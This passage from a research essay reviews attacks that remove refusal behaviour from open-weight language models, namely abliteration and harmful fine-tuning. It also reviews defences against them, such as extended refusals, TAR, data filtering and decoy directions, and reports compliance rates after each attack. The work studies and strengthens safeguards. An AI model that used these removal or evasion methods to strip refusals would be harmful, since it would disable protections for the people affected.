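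Tracing refusals to the original training wouldn't show that they rest on understanding, because the developer might have included more examples of them. An experiment has to address several of these explanations together. The most persuasive result would be refusals about minors that survived several kinds of changes to the model, extended to unfamiliar cases, and disappeared when a change in the facts made the request acceptable.

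### Whether better training can make refusals last

Refusals might be fragile because any refusal is easy to remove, or because of how developers currently train them. Defences against removal help distinguish these possibilities.

Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that short, uniform refusals produce a concentrated signal that is easy to find and erase. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals for 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal began with a neutral overview of the topic, then declined the request, and then gave an ethical reason. They combined these with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers, fine-tuned three models on the mixture, and abliterated both the original and the fine-tuned versions. The table shows the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each version refused before and after abliteration.

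| Model | Original refusals | Extended refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100 → 20.7 | 100 → 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100 → 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100 → 96.7 |

Abliteration also did more damage to the models with extended refusals. The original models' replies all stayed coherent, but only 89.1% of those from the extended version of Llama-2 did. The smallest Qwen became much worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers take this as a sign that refusal had become harder to separate from the models' other functions.

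The refusal rates may be somewhat too high. The judge classified replies only as safe or unsafe, so it could have counted a harmless overview or an incoherent reply as a refusal. For each model, the researchers removed the single direction that reduced refusals the most while keeping at least 70% of replies coherent. Removing several directions in turn, or fine-tuning the model, might reduce refusals further.

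The experiment also suggests another way selective loss could happen. If a developer wrote long, varied refusals about child exploitation and short, uniform refusals of adult fiction, abliteration might spare the first kind because of their length and variety, even if the model understood both subjects equally well.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR, a defence against fine-tuning. During training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps. It then adjusts the starting weights so that the model would still behave safely after the attack.

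TAR protected refusals only slightly. After five fine-tuning attacks, Llama 3 8B with TAR fulfilled an average of 63.9% of harmful requests (the paper's text gives 61.7%), compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. Even before any attack, TAR lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

TAR worked much better at suppressing knowledge. On multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, where guessing would score 25%, the undefended model scored 70.5%. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before the attacks and an average of 35.2% after them. Its score on other subjects also dropped, from 67.3% to 54.7%. It may be easier to keep a model from recovering knowledge than to keep it refusing, because a model that only refuses still has the ability the attacker wants.

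Later tests found more weaknesses in TAR. Kuo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with TAR and then abliterated it, an attack TAR wasn't designed to resist. Compliance rose from 5% to 26% on the benchmark where the ordinary model had gone from 13% to 85%, and from 4% to at least 62% on a second benchmark. Training against one kind of tampering gave only partial protection against another.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on 21 open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3 8B with TAR and four other defences. They applied nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning, and tried 40 settings for each. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74 while keeping at least 90% of its original score on a test of general abilities. Choosing the worst result from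 hundreds of runs makes the defences look weaker than a typical attack would, but a determined attacker can choose in the same way.

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning the harmful material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biological text, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo earlier defences within several hundred steps, and that two other groups found TAR struggled against fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

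The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. Filtering would also be harder to apply to sexual content about minors. A developer who wants a model to write adult fiction can't remove all sexual text, and removing only the sexual text about minors may leave the model able to combine what it knows about sex with what it knows about children.

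These results suggest that refusals don't have to depend on a single direction, since changing the training text made them much harder to abliterate. But none of the five defended models that Hossain and colleagues tested resisted every kind of tampering, and that may be impossible for any refusal if the model keeps the underlying ability.

### Resistance without understanding

A refusal that resists removal may still have nothing to do with understanding. The clearest example is a defence that leaves the refusal mechanism alone and misleads the attacker. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) rewired a few neurons that had little effect on the model. These neurons now detect how strongly a request activates the refusal direction and add a large signal at right angles to it. The signal grows with roughly the square of the activation, and harmless requests trigger it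 much less.

Someone who compares average activations for harmful and harmless requests will then mostly find the decoy. If the decoy contributes ten times as much to the difference as the true refusal direction does, the computed direction will be about 84 degrees from the true one. Erasing the computed direction mainly removes the decoy.

In Llama 3 8B, the defence reduced compliance after standard abliteration from 85% to 1.8%. Across 200 edits attempted by the automated program that Orr used, the highest compliance was 18%, compared with 88.7% without the defence. But an attacker who repeatedly searched for new directions raised compliance to 65%, compared with 58% for the best defence that requires further training. Muhamed and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't fine-tune the model and has no copy of the original, so the defence is little use for a model whose ordinary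 weights are already public.

Each run of the method takes about two minutes on one processor and teaches the model nothing about harm. The refusals come from the same components as before, so if they were unconnected to reasons, they still are. A developer could protect a refusal to discuss chess in the same way, or with TAR, which trains a behaviour to survive tampering whether or not there is a good reason for it. Filtering can produce a model that fails to supply dangerous information because it lacks the knowledge, even if it has never learned to refuse.

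Extended refusals are the hardest case because their training text includes ethical reasons. The models may have learned to refuse for those reasons, or the length and variety of the text may have spread the refusal signal over more directions. A control experiment could replace each ethical reason with an equally long and varied passage unrelated to why the request is harmful. If the refusals survived abliteration just as well, something other than the reasons must have protected them. If they survived less well, the reasons probably contributed, though a model can learn to recite a reason without using it to decide.
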